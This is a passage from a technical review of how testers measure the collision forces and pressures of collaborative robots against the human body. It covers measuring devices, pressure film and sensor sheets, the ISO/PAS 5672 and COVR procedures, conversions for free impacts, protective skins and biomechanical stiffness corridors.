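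The pad also makes the device softer than its spring alone, because both compress under the same force. Their combined stiffness k follows from 1/k = 1/k_spring + 1/k_pad. For example, if the pad had a stiffness of 300 N/mm and the spring 75 N/mm, the device would have a stiffness of 60 N/mm. A blow with the same energy would then produce about 11% less force than on the spring alone.

DGUV lets testers use the 75 N/mm spring for every body part if the robot cannot reach the head or neck, because in its experience changing the spring alters the measured force only slightly. But a 1 J blow would produce √(2 × 1 × 40,000) ≈ 283 N on an ideal 40 N/mm spring and 387 N, or 37% more, on an ideal 75 N/mm spring. DGUV's experience may come from robots that detect the contact and stop. Using the stiffer spring throughout is safe for most purposes because it gives higher readings, but it can lead testers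 to slow the robot more than necessary. Zimmermann and colleagues consider a result valid only if the tester used and documented the correct stiffness.

Some devices can change stiffness without a change of springs. D'Antona, Farsoni and colleagues (2025), in *A Variable Stiffness System for Impact Analysis in Collaborative Robotics Applications*, built one that does this by rotating a pair of M-shaped steel springs. The device's stiffness cannot exceed about 60 N/mm, according to *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics*, a review of 68 studies by Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026). That is too soft to represent a hand by the values in DGUV's table.

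### From the load cell to a maximum force

DGUV recommends at least 1,000 force readings per second. In the spring model, the force takes about 20 milliseconds to peak when a robot with an effective mass of 12 kg hits a trapped hand, so at the minimum recommended rate the device would take about 20 readings before the peak.

The software then applies a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes in the signal and suppresses fast ones such as electrical noise. DGUV sets the cut-off at 100 Hz because even very fast contacts normally contain no higher frequencies. With DGUV's settings, a 50 Hz vibration passes almost unchanged, a 100 Hz vibration shrinks to 71% of its height and a 200 Hz one to about 6%. The cut-off seems reasonable, since Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which most of the signal from an impact lay between 2 and 68 Hz.

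The device's moving parts also act as a filter, which software settings cannot turn off. Hartmann and colleagues cite tests in which devices gave readings that were too low for impacts shorter than about 10 milliseconds, because the plate and spring could not respond in time. This should have little effect on measurements for the trapped hand in the example, but a blow to a free hand can last less than 10 milliseconds.

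Some devices process the signal further, so the value they display may be partly calculated. IFA, the institute formerly called BGIA, developed one that adjusts its readings for the collision speed and the inertia of the body part. The inertia adjustment is based on studies of volunteers.

COVR's protocol for trapped body parts splits the recording half a second after first contact. The impact limit applies before that point and the pinching limit after it. Pressure measurements must be split the same way, which is difficult with film.

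### Pressure film

Pressure film is a plastic sheet coated with microscopic capsules of colourless dye. Pressure breaks the capsules, and the dye reacts with a developer to leave a red mark. Some capsules are stronger than others, so higher pressure breaks more of them and produces a deeper red.

After the blow, the tester scans the film. Software measures the depth of colour at each point and converts it to a pressure with a calibration curve, which the manufacturer obtains by pressing samples of film with known loads. The film's supplier, Sensor Products, gives an accuracy of ±2% with optical equipment, or ±10% if a person judges the colour by eye. Temperature and humidity affect the colour, and the supplier specifies 20 to 90% relative humidity and 20 to 35 °C, though a cold warehouse could be below that temperature range.

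Broken capsules cannot close again. If the pressure at a point rises to 200 N/cm² and then drops to 100, the mark still shows 200. If it later rises to 250, more capsules break and the mark darkens. The film therefore records the highest pressure at each point but not when it occurred. If a gripper finger rocks from one edge to the other, both edges leave marks as if they had pressed at the same time.

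This causes a problem when an impact turns into a pinch. On the back of the non-dominant hand, a film reading of 300 N/cm² would be below the impact limit of 380 if it came from the initial blow, but above the pinching limit of 190 if the robot kept pressing that hard. The film would look the same in both cases. A tester could scale the pressure down in proportion to the recorded force, but this assumes the contact area stayed the same.

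Testers also need the right grade of film, because each covers a limited range. The supplier's "super low" grade covers about 49 to 245 N/cm² and its "low" grade about 245 to 981 N/cm². The two limits for the back of the hand fall within the ranges of different grades, so checking both takes two films and probably two blows. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes drop tests on the joints of humanoid robots with medium-grade film, which starts at about 981 N/cm². This grade suits a joint falling from 1 m, but it would stay blank at the pressures where people begin to feel pain.

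COVR recommends covering film with a PTFE sheet less than 0.05 mm thick to protect it. It also recommends a microfibre cloth less than 0.5 mm thick, because tiny bumps on a rough surface can otherwise leave marks of very high pressure. One part of the protocol requires the sensitive area to cover the whole contact, but another specifies 30 to 90% of the contact. Full coverage makes more sense, since the highest pressure could otherwise fall outside the sensor.

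### Electronic sensor sheets

An electronic sheet records pressure as contact happens. *Analysis of Comfort during Transfer by a Dual-Arm Care Robot* describes a common design from the company Tekscan, in which two polyester films each carry 32 conductive strips. The strips on one film cross those on the other, forming 1,024 sensing points. In a resistive sheet like this, pressure lowers the electrical resistance where two strips cross.

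The main advantage of a sheet over film is that it records how pressure changes over time. For example, it can show that the pressure reached 300 N/cm² during the impact and then settled at 150 N/cm². Both the sensing material and the electronics have to be fast enough to do this. The sheet in the Magdeburg impact tests took about 2,070 readings per second, and Hartmann and colleagues report rates of 10,000 to 20,000 for the electronics built by D'Antona and colleagues.

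Film shows much finer detail. Sensor Products gives a resolution of 5 to 15 thousandths of a millimetre, whereas the cells in the Mainz sheet were about 1 mm across. Readings from resistive sheets also tend to drift slowly upward under a constant load, which matters more for a pinch lasting several seconds than for a brief impact.

The pressure on a sheet can also exceed the range it can measure. A cell at its maximum value shows only that the true pressure is at least that high, so COVR advises testers to choose the highest sensitivity at which no cell stays at its maximum.

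D'Antona and colleagues cite two comparisons of electronic sheets with film. In artificial knee joints, the sheets measured contact areas 11 to 36% larger than film did. A larger reading is not necessarily more accurate, though they present it as a sign of greater reliability. The other comparison is more convincing because the researchers pressed a cylindrical peg against a steel plate with known forces. The electronic sheet was more accurate than film, especially for area and pressure. The errors could be different in a collision test, though, because a steel plate doesn't give way like a rubber pad.

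Both types of sensor are less accurate with curved or sharp tools. Hartmann and colleagues explain that a flat sheet can bulge when a tool pushes into the pad, creating pressure peaks that would not occur on skin. They cite errors of up to 10% from this effect.

### How resolution changes the peak

A sensor cell measures the average pressure over its area, so a large cell can understate a narrow peak. The grid below shows an invented example of a tool corner pressing on the device, with 1 × 1 mm cells and pressures in N/cm².

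| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 240 | 120 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The peak is 240 N/cm², well above the pinching limit of 190 for the back of the non-dominant hand. A sheet with 2 × 2 mm cells would combine each group of four values:

- A1, B1, A2 and B2 average 85 N/cm²;
- C1, D1, C2 and D2 average 55 N/cm²;
- A3, B3, A4 and B4 average 55 N/cm²;
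- C3, D3, C4 and D4 average 45 N/cm².

The reported peak drops from 240 to 85 N/cm², and the robot passes. If the sheet lay 1 mm further across and 1 mm further down, one of its cells would cover the four values in the middle and report 140 N/cm². The robot would still pass, but the reading would be 65% higher for the same contact.

Smoothing has a similar effect. If software replaces each value with the average of the 3 × 3 block around it, the value at B2 falls to 82 N/cm². The total force is only 9.6 N, so the load cell reading would not indicate a problem either.

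The high resolution of pressure film can be a drawback. At 0.01 mm, film divides a square millimetre into 10,000 points, and a speck of dirt could produce the highest reading. A fair comparison with the Mainz pressure limits would average the film image over areas the size of the Mainz cells. ISO's table of contents for the published version of ISO/PAS 5672 lists an annex on reducing the resolution of pressure images. Matching the cell size would still not fully reproduce the Mainz method, which also involved large corrections at the corners of the plunger.

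### What ISO/PAS 5672 requires

ISO's final draft of the specification, from July 2023, describes how a device must respond to a load but leaves its construction to the manufacturer. The reference is a curve from experiments on people, which shows the force on a body part at each depth of compression. The force typically rises slowly at first and then more steeply. The draft approximates this with two straight lines:

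- F₁(d) = c₁ × (d − d₀) for the flat part, from depth d₀ to d₁;
- F₂(d) = c₂ × (d − d₁) + F₁(d₁) for the steep part, from d₁ up to the impact limit.

Here c₁ and c₂ are the slopes of the lines, and D₁ = d₁ − d₀ is the length of the flat part. A device's flat part must be no longer than the reference's, the force at the end of that part (c₁ × D₁) must be no higher than the reference's, and its steep part must have at least 75% of the reference slope.

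As a made-up example, suppose the reference curve for a hand had a flat part of 4 mm at 5 N/mm, followed by a steep part at 75 N/mm. The force would be 20 N at the end of the flat part, and a blow of 0.56 J would bring it to the impact limit of 280 N. The draft would also accept a device with a steep part of only 56 N/mm. The same blow would then produce about 243 N, or 13% less. A robot could therefore exceed the limit on the reference curve and still pass on this device.

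The draft lets manufacturers leave out the flat part, which has little effect. In the example, a device with only a 75 N/mm spring would read about 290 N instead of 280 N. The draft also sets no upper limit on the steepness, but it advises against a slope above the reference because a stiffer device gives higher readings and makes the robot less efficient. The tolerance does permit a device that reads too low, which is the more dangerous error.

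A machine calibrates the device by compressing it at 1 mm per second until the force reaches the impact limit. The machine must take at least 100 readings per second, with a resolution of 1 N and 0.1 mm or better, and the tester must not filter the signal. The object pressing on the device must have the same shape as the one used in the experiments that produced the reference curve. The plate has almost no momentum at this speed, so the procedure cannot show how the device behaves in a fast collision.

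The draft recommends sensors with a range at least 20% above the highest limit they must check. A force sensor would need to reach 336 N for a hand and 528 N for a thigh, and the thigh figure is slightly above the CBSF-75's 500 N. The draft requires a 100 Hz filter for force signals and continuous pressure signals, and the filter must not shift the signal in time. It affects a pressure sheet only if the sheet takes at least 600 readings per second. Film has no signal to filter, so it may keep brief spikes that the filter would remove from an electronic reading.

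ISO limits the specification to professional use in industry and services. It excludes consumer and medical robots, although testers may apply the methods to them where appropriate. It also excludes friction, shearing, falls, and electrical and chemical hazards, so a gripper that scrapes along an arm could graze the skin and still pass. ISO's draft report on moving machinery proposes a limit for sideways force, but a device whose plate moves only in line with its spring cannot measure that force.

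### How well devices agree

IFA built a test bench that can hit different measuring devices in the same way. IFA's *Analysis of force/pressure measuring instruments for uniform evaluation* describes a comparison, which ended in June 2020, of three types of device with various springs and pads. Under the same load, their readings generally differed by 5 to 10%, more than the electrical error that manufacturers state. IFA's *Correct evaluation of collaborative robot safety* (2021) gives the same range. At a limit of 280 N, that difference is 14 to 28 N, while the stated error for the CBSF-75 is 3 N.

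Zimmermann and colleagues, who work at IFA, published a more detailed comparison of three devices in 2022. It used the same kind of equipment and may well draw on the same project, so it is not independent confirmation. They kept the manufacturers anonymous and tested the devices in three ways:

1. They compressed the pads and springs separately and then together, using a flat disc 50 mm across and a ball-shaped tip with a radius of 25 mm.
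2. A linear motor pushed a rod 10 mm towards each device at various speeds. They positioned the device so that a slow push produced 200 N.
3. A pendulum struck each device with 0.5 or 1 J, five times for each combination of spring and pad.

The pendulum readings differed between devices by about 5% on average, and by up to 10% with the same settings. Readings from repeated blows to the same device varied much less, with average standard deviations of 0.4 to 1.4%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from consistent differences between devices, which repeating the test would not remove.

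The devices' measurements differed more with softer pads. One manufacturer made its Shore 10 pad from foam, which was less stiff than the rubber the other two used, even though all three pads had the same nominal hardness. Shore hardness mainly describes the surface of a material, so Zimmermann and colleagues question whether it is enough to specify a pad. They suggest that using a single hard pad could make results easier to compare, but it would imitate soft body parts like the abdomen less well.

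In the motor tests, one device had a larger error. At high speeds, its peak force was 10 to 25% above the force measured in a slow push to the same depth. Its moving parts weighed about 1.5 kg, much more than those of the other two devices, and kept moving after the rod had stopped.

A simple energy calculation shows why the weight matters. If the rod stops abruptly when the force is F₀, a plate of mass m moving at speed v compresses the spring further, until the force reaches √(F₀² + mkv²). With a 75 N/mm spring, a force of 200 N and a speed of 0.4 m/s, the peak would be:

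- about 241 N for a 1.5 kg plate, or 20% too high;
- about 209 N for a 0.3 kg plate, or 4% too high.

The 100 Hz filter would not remove this error, because a 1.5 kg plate on that spring vibrates at only about 36 Hz. Zimmermann and colleagues do not consider the overshoot dangerous, since it makes the robot appear more forceful than it is, but the higher reading can make a company run the robot more slowly. In tests with a robot, they found that different control settings could reduce the overshoot. They recommend that manufacturers state the moving mass and that calibration include a defined impact, which a slow push at 1 mm per second does not provide.

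IFA warns that differences between devices could distort the market as well as undermine safety. A collision that measures 270 N on one device could measure 297 N on another that reads 10% higher, so the same robot could pass one test and fail the other.

Hartmann and colleagues describe much greater disagreement, with force peaks that vary by hundreds of newtons in some comparisons. The IFA bench results do not support differences that large between devices with the same settings. Results from different laboratories can also vary because of differences in the robot, the mounting and the aim. In *Analysis of Interlaboratory Safety Related Tests*, Scibilia, Valori and colleagues (2021) examined how much results varied when laboratories performed the same test under slightly different conditions. Hartmann and colleagues also cite the overshoot of 10 to 25% as a fault of pressure sensors, but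 Zimmermann and colleagues measured it in the force signal of one device.

Much less is known about how well pressure readings agree. Zimmermann and colleagues did not compare pressure sensors, and Hartmann and colleagues report that the results from Scibilia and colleagues varied widely when the robot struck with a cylindrical tool. This gap is serious because, according to DGUV, pressure from the edges of tools and workpieces usually decides whether a robot passes a pinching test.

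## Running a test on a real robot

A tester with a suitable device still has to decide where the robot should hit it, how often and at what speed. Two COVR protocols from 2021 set out the steps. *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (ROB-LIE-3) covers impacts on a body part that can move away, and *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object* (ROB-LIE-4) covers a body part trapped against an obstacle. Both use the example of an arm that moves parts beside an operator. When a part slips, the operator reaches in to straighten it, and the arm could knock the operator's forearm aside or trap a hand.

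### From possible contacts to a test plan

The company installing the robot starts with a risk assessment, listing the foreseeable ways the robot could hit or trap somebody. Reaching for a slipped part counts as foreseeable, but COVR typically leaves out vandalism and operators who lose consciousness. ISO's *Robotics* (2023), the specification ISO/PAS 5672, does not cover how to identify these contacts. DGUV wants installers to keep contacts to a minimum, for example with light curtains or limits on the robot's range of motion, so the test should cover only the contacts that remain.

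The tester then writes a plan with one row for each combination of contact, tool, workpiece, posture, speed and body part. Four contact points, two grippers and three workpieces give 24 rows, or 72 collisions at three runs each. For free impacts, COVR recommends concentrating on the most dangerous and likely contacts and noting why the tester left out the others. For trapped body parts, the tester has to test every row.

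Each row also needs limits and a device setting. For a free impact on the forearm muscle, COVR lists limits of 320 N and 360 N/cm² and a device stiffness of 40 N/mm.

### Mounting the device and repeating the contact

The device needs a support at least 20 times as stiff as its stiffest spring. For a 75 N/mm spring, the support must be at least 1,500 N/mm, so a 280 N blow compresses the spring by 3.7 mm but bends the support by less than 0.2 mm. A softer support would move more and lower the reading. In one test in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, an industrial arm weighing about 255 kg hit the device at 0.4 m/s and moved the table under it.

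The robot has to run exactly as it will at work, with its final program, tools and workpieces, after an hour of warming up. The tester switches on its safety functions but turns off any other protection that is not safety-rated, since nobody can rely on it in an accident. Each test then follows the same steps:

1. Move the arm slowly to the contact point and place the device so that the arm almost touches it, with the plate at right angles to the motion.
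2. Move the arm back along its path, far enough for it to reach its programmed speed before contact.
3. Photograph the set-up with a reference number, start recording and run the program.
4. Save the signals and, if the arm is still pressing on the device, free it under manual control.
5. Straighten the pad, fit fresh pressure film and repeat the test twice.

COVR suggests measuring only force at first, so that no film is used up if the force already exceeds its limit. If the device does not fit at a test point, the tester can look for another point on the path where the robot has a similar speed and posture. If there is none, the robot must move slowly enough at the original point for a person to avoid it easily.

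### Passing, failing and slowing down

For a trapped body part, the tester records the highest force in the first half-second and the highest force after that, when the pinching limit applies. Pressure film gives only one peak, so COVR uses it for both periods. That peak must therefore meet the stricter pinching limit, even if all the pressure came from the initial impact.

The highest of the three runs has to stay within the limit. A robot with readings of 270, 275 and 285 N fails a limit of 280 N, even though the average is 277 N.

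After a failed test, the tester usually slows the robot and tries again. Force rises roughly in proportion to speed, so after a reading of 350 N at 0.40 m/s, the next speed to try might be about 0.32 m/s. When Kirschner and colleagues timed this process, setting up one position took about half an hour and finding the highest speed that met the limit took around six rounds, for a total of 0.87 hours. They estimate that testing three contact points and two body parts would take 5.2 hours, without any pressure measurements.

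The delay also affects planning. Schneider, Seizmeir and colleagues point out in *Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Additional Padding* that companies learn the permitted speed only at the end of a project, after they have spent the money.

The test report lists the device, sensors, filter settings, robot posture, speed, safety settings and results, and becomes part of the risk assessment. Some companies hire a test house to run the test. The Danish Technological Institute's specialists visit the site, help find the critical contact points and advise on design changes if the robot exceeds a limit, according to the institute's *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots*. COVR recommends backing up the program and locking the controller after the robot passes, because any program change requires a new validation.

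### Why a fixed device overstates a free impact

Under COVR, the tester mounts the device on a stiff frame, even when testing a collision with a forearm that could swing away. The fixed device measures a higher force than the arm would experience, because it has to stop the robot, whereas a free arm is pushed along with it. ISO lists two ways to account for this, using a device that can move or converting the reading from a fixed one.

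A movable device sits on low-friction rails, with added weights to match the mass of the body part. The carriage built for *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* ran on ball-bearing drawer slides, had a moving mass of 5.3 kg and needed a push of 3.2 N to start moving. This setup works only horizontally, because on vertical rails the carriage's weight of about 52 N would pull it down before the robot touched it. Many robots, however, come down on a person's hand or arm from above, and a cramped workstation may have no room for rails.

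Rustler and colleagues tried hanging weights instead. They filled buckets with 5.6 kg of stones, let the UR10e hit them and calculated the force from how far one bucket swung. At 400 mm/s, the average force was 126 N if the contact lasted 20 milliseconds. They had predicted 190 N and concluded that their prediction was cautious. But if the force rises and falls like half a sine wave, its peak is 1.57 times the average, or about 198 N, so the test does not show that the prediction is cautious.

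### Converting a fixed reading

The conversion follows from the spring model behind the speed formula. The peak force is v√(k × m_R) on a fixed device and v√(k × μ) on a free body part, where μ is the reduced mass. Dividing one by the other removes the speed and the stiffness:

F_free = F_fixed × √(m_H ÷ (m_H + m_R))

The tester has measured F_fixed and can look up the mass of the body part, m_H. The robot's effective mass, m_R, comes from the force curve. At the peak, the fixed device has just stopped the robot and absorbed all its momentum, m_R × v. That momentum equals the area under the curve from first contact to the peak. COVR treats this part of the curve as a quarter of a sine wave, so that the tester needs only the peak force and the time T taken to reach it:

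m_R = (2/π) × F_fixed × T ÷ v

Suppose a robot moving at 0.32 m/s hits a fixed device, and the force peaks at 280 N after 18 milliseconds.

- The area under the curve is 0.637 × 280 × 0.018 ≈ 3.2 N·s.
- The robot's effective mass is 3.2 ÷ 0.32 = 10 kg.
- For a body part of 6 kg, the converted force is 280 × √(6 ÷ 16) ≈ 171 N.

If the limit is 280 N, the robot could hit the free body part at about 0.52 m/s instead of 0.32 m/s. A tester who does not know the speed at contact can use the robot's speed limit. Using the speed limit makes the calculated mass too small and the converted force too high, so the error is on the safe side.

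An error in the time can be dangerous, as COVR's example shows. The fixed device reads 330 N after 0.24 seconds at 0.5 m/s. This gives a robot mass of 101 kg and, for an arm counted as 50 kg, a converted force of 191 N. The time looks about ten times too long, because a 40 N/mm spring would reach 330 N at that speed in about 0.026 seconds. With a time of 0.024 seconds, the robot's mass is 10 kg and the converted force is 301 N, just below the forearm limit of 320 N.

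### How accurate the conversion is

The conversion was tested on three robots, a UR3e, a UR10e and a Doosan M0607. The robots hit a fixed device and then a movable one with a total mass of 4 to 22 kg, at speeds from 50 to 650 mm/s. The tests were repeated with two makes of device and with springs and pads for the abdomen, breastbone and back of the hand.

Across more than 1,000 results, 91% of the converted forces were higher than those measured on the movable device, so the conversion usually overestimates the force, which is the safer error. The mean error was 13.4%, or 12.2 N. The developers suggest multiplying the converted force by a safety factor of 1.1, which would leave fewer than 1% of results too low and reduce the permitted speed by about 9%. In the example above, 171 N would become 189 N.

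COVR's protocol does not include this factor. It also uses a sine-wave shortcut, whereas the developers' validation used either the measured area under the curve or a triangle. For the same peak and time, the shortcut gives a robot mass 27% higher than the triangle does, and therefore a lower converted force. Adding the extra 10% would be sensible.

The mass assumed for the body part matters even more. COVR uses 5 kg for a hand and 50 kg for an arm. Kirschner and colleagues quote much smaller values from ISO/TS 15066: 0.6 kg for a hand, 2 kg for a lower arm and 3 kg for an upper arm. With a 10 kg robot, a fixed reading of 280 N converts to 162 N for a 5 kg hand but only 67 N for a 0.6 kg hand. COVR's values are more cautious, and the ISO/TS 15066 values are also below the range that the developers tested.

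If the motors keep pushing before the force peaks, they could also distort the result, because the calculation counts their push as extra robot mass. For some slow collisions in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, the area under the curve implied a mass of 60 kg for a UR10e, compared with 12.5 kg from a model of the arm. For a 6 kg body part, a reading of 280 N would convert to 84 N with the larger mass and 159 N with the smaller one. The validation included a UR10e and still found few unsafe conversions, so this may not be a common problem. Still, a calculated mass several times that of the arm's moving parts is a good reason to check the result with a movable device.

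### How force changes across the workspace

The force measured at one point on a robot's path is a poor guide to the force elsewhere on it. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) measured 934 collisions in which a UR10e or a KUKA LBR iiwa moved straight down onto a fixed device set up to represent the back of a hand. They varied the speed, the height and the distance from the robot's base. At the same speed, the force could more than double from one place to another, and it was greatest at low heights close to the base.

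They fitted an equation to the results for each robot. The table shows the forces given by the UR10e equation at 0.20 m/s, rounded to the nearest 10 N.

| Height above base | 0.52 m from base (N) | 0.70 m from base (N) | 0.89 m from base (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 m | 400 | 280 | 180 |
| 0.30 m | 300 | 220 | 160 |
| 0.46 m | 200 | 170 | 140 |

The formula in ISO/TS 15066 gives about 210 N for all nine positions. That is about half the actual force at the lowest position near the base, where a robot moving at the calculated speed could far exceed the limit. At the highest and furthest position, the formula overestimates the force by about 50% and slows the robot unnecessarily.

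Turning the arm around its base changed the force by at most 10 N in 117 extra measurements, so a map needs to cover only one vertical slice of the workspace. Svarny and colleagues fitted each equation to measurements from nine positions and three speeds, then checked it against the other measurements. The equations underestimated the force by at most 3.6% for the UR10e and 9.3% for the KUKA. The researchers recommend adding 10% to every prediction.

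Their example leaves out this 10% margin. They state that the UR10e can move at 0.36 m/s at a point 0.8 m from the base and 0.4 m above it without exceeding 280 N. Their equation gives about 283 N there, and with the margin included the highest speed is about 0.32 m/s. A map is also valid only for one robot, contact point, direction and set of safety settings. It is most useful for choosing a good place for a task and a realistic first speed for the test.

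Contact force can depend on the direction in which the robot moves, so each direction needs its own measurements. For the study of protective skins, the same group ran a bare UR10e into a fixed device in three directions from roughly similar distances, using the robot's least restrictive safety settings. The force stayed within the 280 N limit at speeds up to 0.30 m/s when the arm moved down and up to 0.25 m/s when it moved sideways. When the arm moved outwards, the force exceeded the limit even at 0.20 m/s, the lowest speed tested.

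### What protective skins change

The skin in that study, AIRSKIN, consists of soft, air-filled pads with pressure sensors inside. The pads cushion a collision and can also trigger a stop, because contact raises the air pressure. To separate these effects, the team tested robots with no skin, with skin that served only as padding, and with skin connected to the safety controller, recording 2,250 collisions. Two members of the team work for Blue Danube Robotics, which makes the skin.

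The table from *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* shows the average change in peak force compared with a bare robot. The UR10e ran on its least restrictive settings, and the KUKA's own torque sensors could also trigger its strictest stop.

| Robot and use of the skin | Free impact | Fixed device |
|---|---|---|
| UR10e, padding only | −40% | −6% |
| UR10e, skin triggers a safeguard stop | −39% | −10% |
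| UR10e, skin triggers an emergency stop | not measured | −56% |
| KUKA iiwa, padding only | −46% | −32% |
| KUKA iiwa, skin triggers the strictest stop | −45% | −40% |

In a free impact, the cushion accounted for nearly all of the reduction in force. The stop signal made no clear difference, probably because the force peaked before the robot could slow down much. Against a fixed device, the robot keeps pushing, so how it stops matters far more. On the UR10e, the same pad reduced the force by 10% or 56%, depending on which safety input it was connected to.

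With the emergency stop, the UR10e met the force limits at 0.45 m/s in all three directions, about three and a half times the 0.13 m/s that ISO/TS 15066 allows for a trapped hand. However, after the impact, the arm stayed against the measuring device and kept pressing with less than 140 N, instead of bouncing back as it usually did.

The team also added the energy stored in the pad to the speed formula:

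v = √(F² ÷ (k × μ) + d² × k_s ÷ μ)

Here d is the distance the pad can compress and k_s is its stiffness. With d = 16 mm and k_s = 3,000 N/m, the pad stores about 0.38 J and is fully compressed when the force reaches 48 N. For a trapped hand, the UR10e's speed limit rises from 0.26 to 0.35 m/s under the impact limit and from 0.13 to 0.26 m/s under the pinching limit. This version predicted the forces on padded robots better than the original, but it cannot account for different stops.

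A heavy robot can be unsafe near a wall even with padding. The 255 kg industrial arm exerted less than 280 N in free impacts at up to 0.6 m/s, even without a skin. Against a fixed device, it exerted more than 500 N in one direction at speeds above 0.30 m/s, even though the skin triggered a stop. A tester who assumes that a person can always step back would miss this danger.

### One robot, several permitted speeds

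Even with the same robot and device, testers can reach different results because ISO/TS 15066 is unclear about a brief blow to a trapped hand. Kirschner and colleagues worked through the possible interpretations for the UR10e:

- If the brief contact counts as an impact on a hand with its normal mass, the formula allows 1.25 m/s.
- If it counts as an impact on a hand that cannot move, the formula allows 0.28 m/s.
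- If it counts as pinching, the tester has to measure the force and keep even the first peak below 140 N.
- If the tester measures the force but accepts the contact as brief, the limit for the first peak is 280 N.

The last two interpretations also lead to different speeds. At the point 0.8 m from the base and 0.4 m above it, the equation from Svarny and colleagues allows the UR10e about 0.16 m/s under the lower limit and 0.36 m/s under the higher one, before the 10% margin. Across all the interpretations, the most permissive allows nearly eight times the speed of the strictest.

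COVR's half-second rule avoids most of this confusion for force, and the higher limit can apply to a robot that reliably bounces back. The tester has to confirm that the robot does so with the final safety settings, because connecting the skin to the emergency stop made the UR10e keep pressing on the device. In the tests by Svarny and colleagues, the KUKA did not bounce back, so the lower limit could determine its speed.

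Kirschner and colleagues recommend calling a contact constrained or unconstrained, depending on whether the body part can move, and its phases dynamic or quasi-static, depending on how long the force lasts. A short blow to a trapped hand, which now falls between two definitions, would then be constrained and dynamic.

Scibilia and colleagues reported in 2021 that users and installers were still unsure exactly how to measure. *Proficiency Testing for Contact Force Evaluation in Collaborative Robot Systems* (Rathmair, Haspl and Hofbaur, 2021) proposed three rounds of comparison tests between laboratories because no uniform procedure existed. ISO/PAS 5672 has since provided a common procedure, with report templates and worked examples for a pick-and-place robot and a mobile picker.

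## How closely the device stands in for human tissue

A reading is valid only if the measuring device gives way roughly as the body part would. A common procedure helps laboratories get the same reading from the same robot, but that reading could still be a force that a real arm would never experience. IFA and Fraunhofer IFF therefore went back to the Magdeburg volunteer data to work out how stiff people are, and their values differ a good deal from the stiffness of the springs that DGUV recommends.

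### What a stand-in has to copy

Flesh gets stiffer as it compresses, while an ordinary steel spring keeps the same stiffness. For a blow of a given energy, a device half as stiff as the body part gives a peak force reading about 29% too low, and one twice as stiff gives a reading about 41% too high.

Tissue also damps a blow, because it resists more when the load is fast and returns less energy than it absorbs. *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021) reports that slow pressing gave flatter force curves than pendulum impacts did. A steel spring behaves almost the same at any speed, so one spring cannot match tissue in both a pinch and an impact. The difference in returned energy matters less, because a tester needs only the highest force.

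A device on a rigid frame represents a trapped body part. To account for the effective mass of a body part that is free to move, the tester has to mount the device on rails or use a calculation.

The device should also spread pressure as flesh does. Skin and fat fold around the corner of a tool and spread some of the load. The device's peak pressures can match those on a person only if its rubber pad does this to the same degree. The German work on stiffness does not settle this point, because it relates force only to depth.

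### How the institutes drew the corridors

A biomechanical corridor is a band on a graph of force against depth that shows how far volunteers' curves vary around a typical one. Car-safety researchers use corridors to check crash-test dummies. Behrens and Zimmermann drew them for 24 body locations, using only the pendulum blows with the 14 mm aluminium block. They left out the blows with the foam disc because the foam compressed along with the flesh and they could not separate the two compressions. They also left out the slow presses, whose flatter curves would have led to softer devices and lower readings.

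They built each corridor in four steps:

1. They divided the force readings from each blow by that blow's peak, so that every curve ran from 0 to 100%.
2. At equal steps along this scale, they noted the actual force and depth in every blow.
3. At each step, they fitted a log-normal distribution to the forces and another to the depths, and took the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.
4. They plotted the medians as the typical curve and drew a box around each point from the 25th to the 75th percentiles. The outermost corners of the boxes form the edges of the corridor.

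A device should copy a curve slightly above the typical one. This curve combines the median depth with the 75th-percentile force, so that it ends at the proposed force limit. A device that follows it is stiffer than the typical volunteer and should give slightly high readings for most people.

A further adjustment made the curves even stiffer. The proposed force limits come from tests with the foam disc, and people tolerate more force from the disc than from the small block. Behrens and Zimmermann therefore multiplied all the forces on each curve by a single factor, chosen so that the highest force matched the limit. For the forearm muscle, this raised the highest force from 118 to 170 N and the stiffness by 44%.

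They justify this adjustment with the contact-size experiment that Panasonic commissioned. They report that blocks of different sizes caused pain at similar average depths but different forces. Lucas and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment, and in their slow presses the largest block caused pain at a lower force than the medium one. A wider block should meet more resistance at the same depth, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile. If the adjustment is too large, devices will read too high, which is safer than reading too low.

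Behrens and Zimmermann approximated each curve with two straight lines, as ISO's draft does. The forearm muscle has a stiffness of 6.4 N/mm for the first 6.6 mm, the soft "toe" of the curve, and 20.9 N/mm after that.

Some of the curves are less certain than others. The team could not hold every body part completely still, so the depths for places such as the deltoid and the shin include some movement of the limb. They observed that this movement began only after the straight part of the curve, so it would not affect the stiffness values. They did not strike the neck muscle, so they estimated its curve from that of the chewing muscle. The volunteers were meant to be relaxed, but a tensed muscle can be about twice as stiff as a relaxed one. A worker who sees the robot coming may tense up and therefore be hit harder than the device shows.

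Behrens, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Development of Biomechanical Response Curves for the Calibration of Biofidelic Measuring Devices*, added a confidence region around each curve to show whether there were enough data. They also insist that limits and curves come from the same data and method. The 2021 curves do not quite meet that condition. They end at 130 N for the forehead and the deltoid, while the limits that Behrens and colleagues proposed in 2022 are 150 N for the forehead and 110 N for the deltoid. One likely reason for the difference is that the 2022 limits use a log-logistic distribution instead of a log-normal one.

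### Five springs and one pad

Behrens and Zimmermann sorted the body locations into five groups so that companies would not need to buy 24 measuring devices. Each group has a commercially available spring with a stiffness of 10, 25, 40, 75 or 150 N/mm. All five use the same 7 mm rubber pad with a Shore A hardness of 70.

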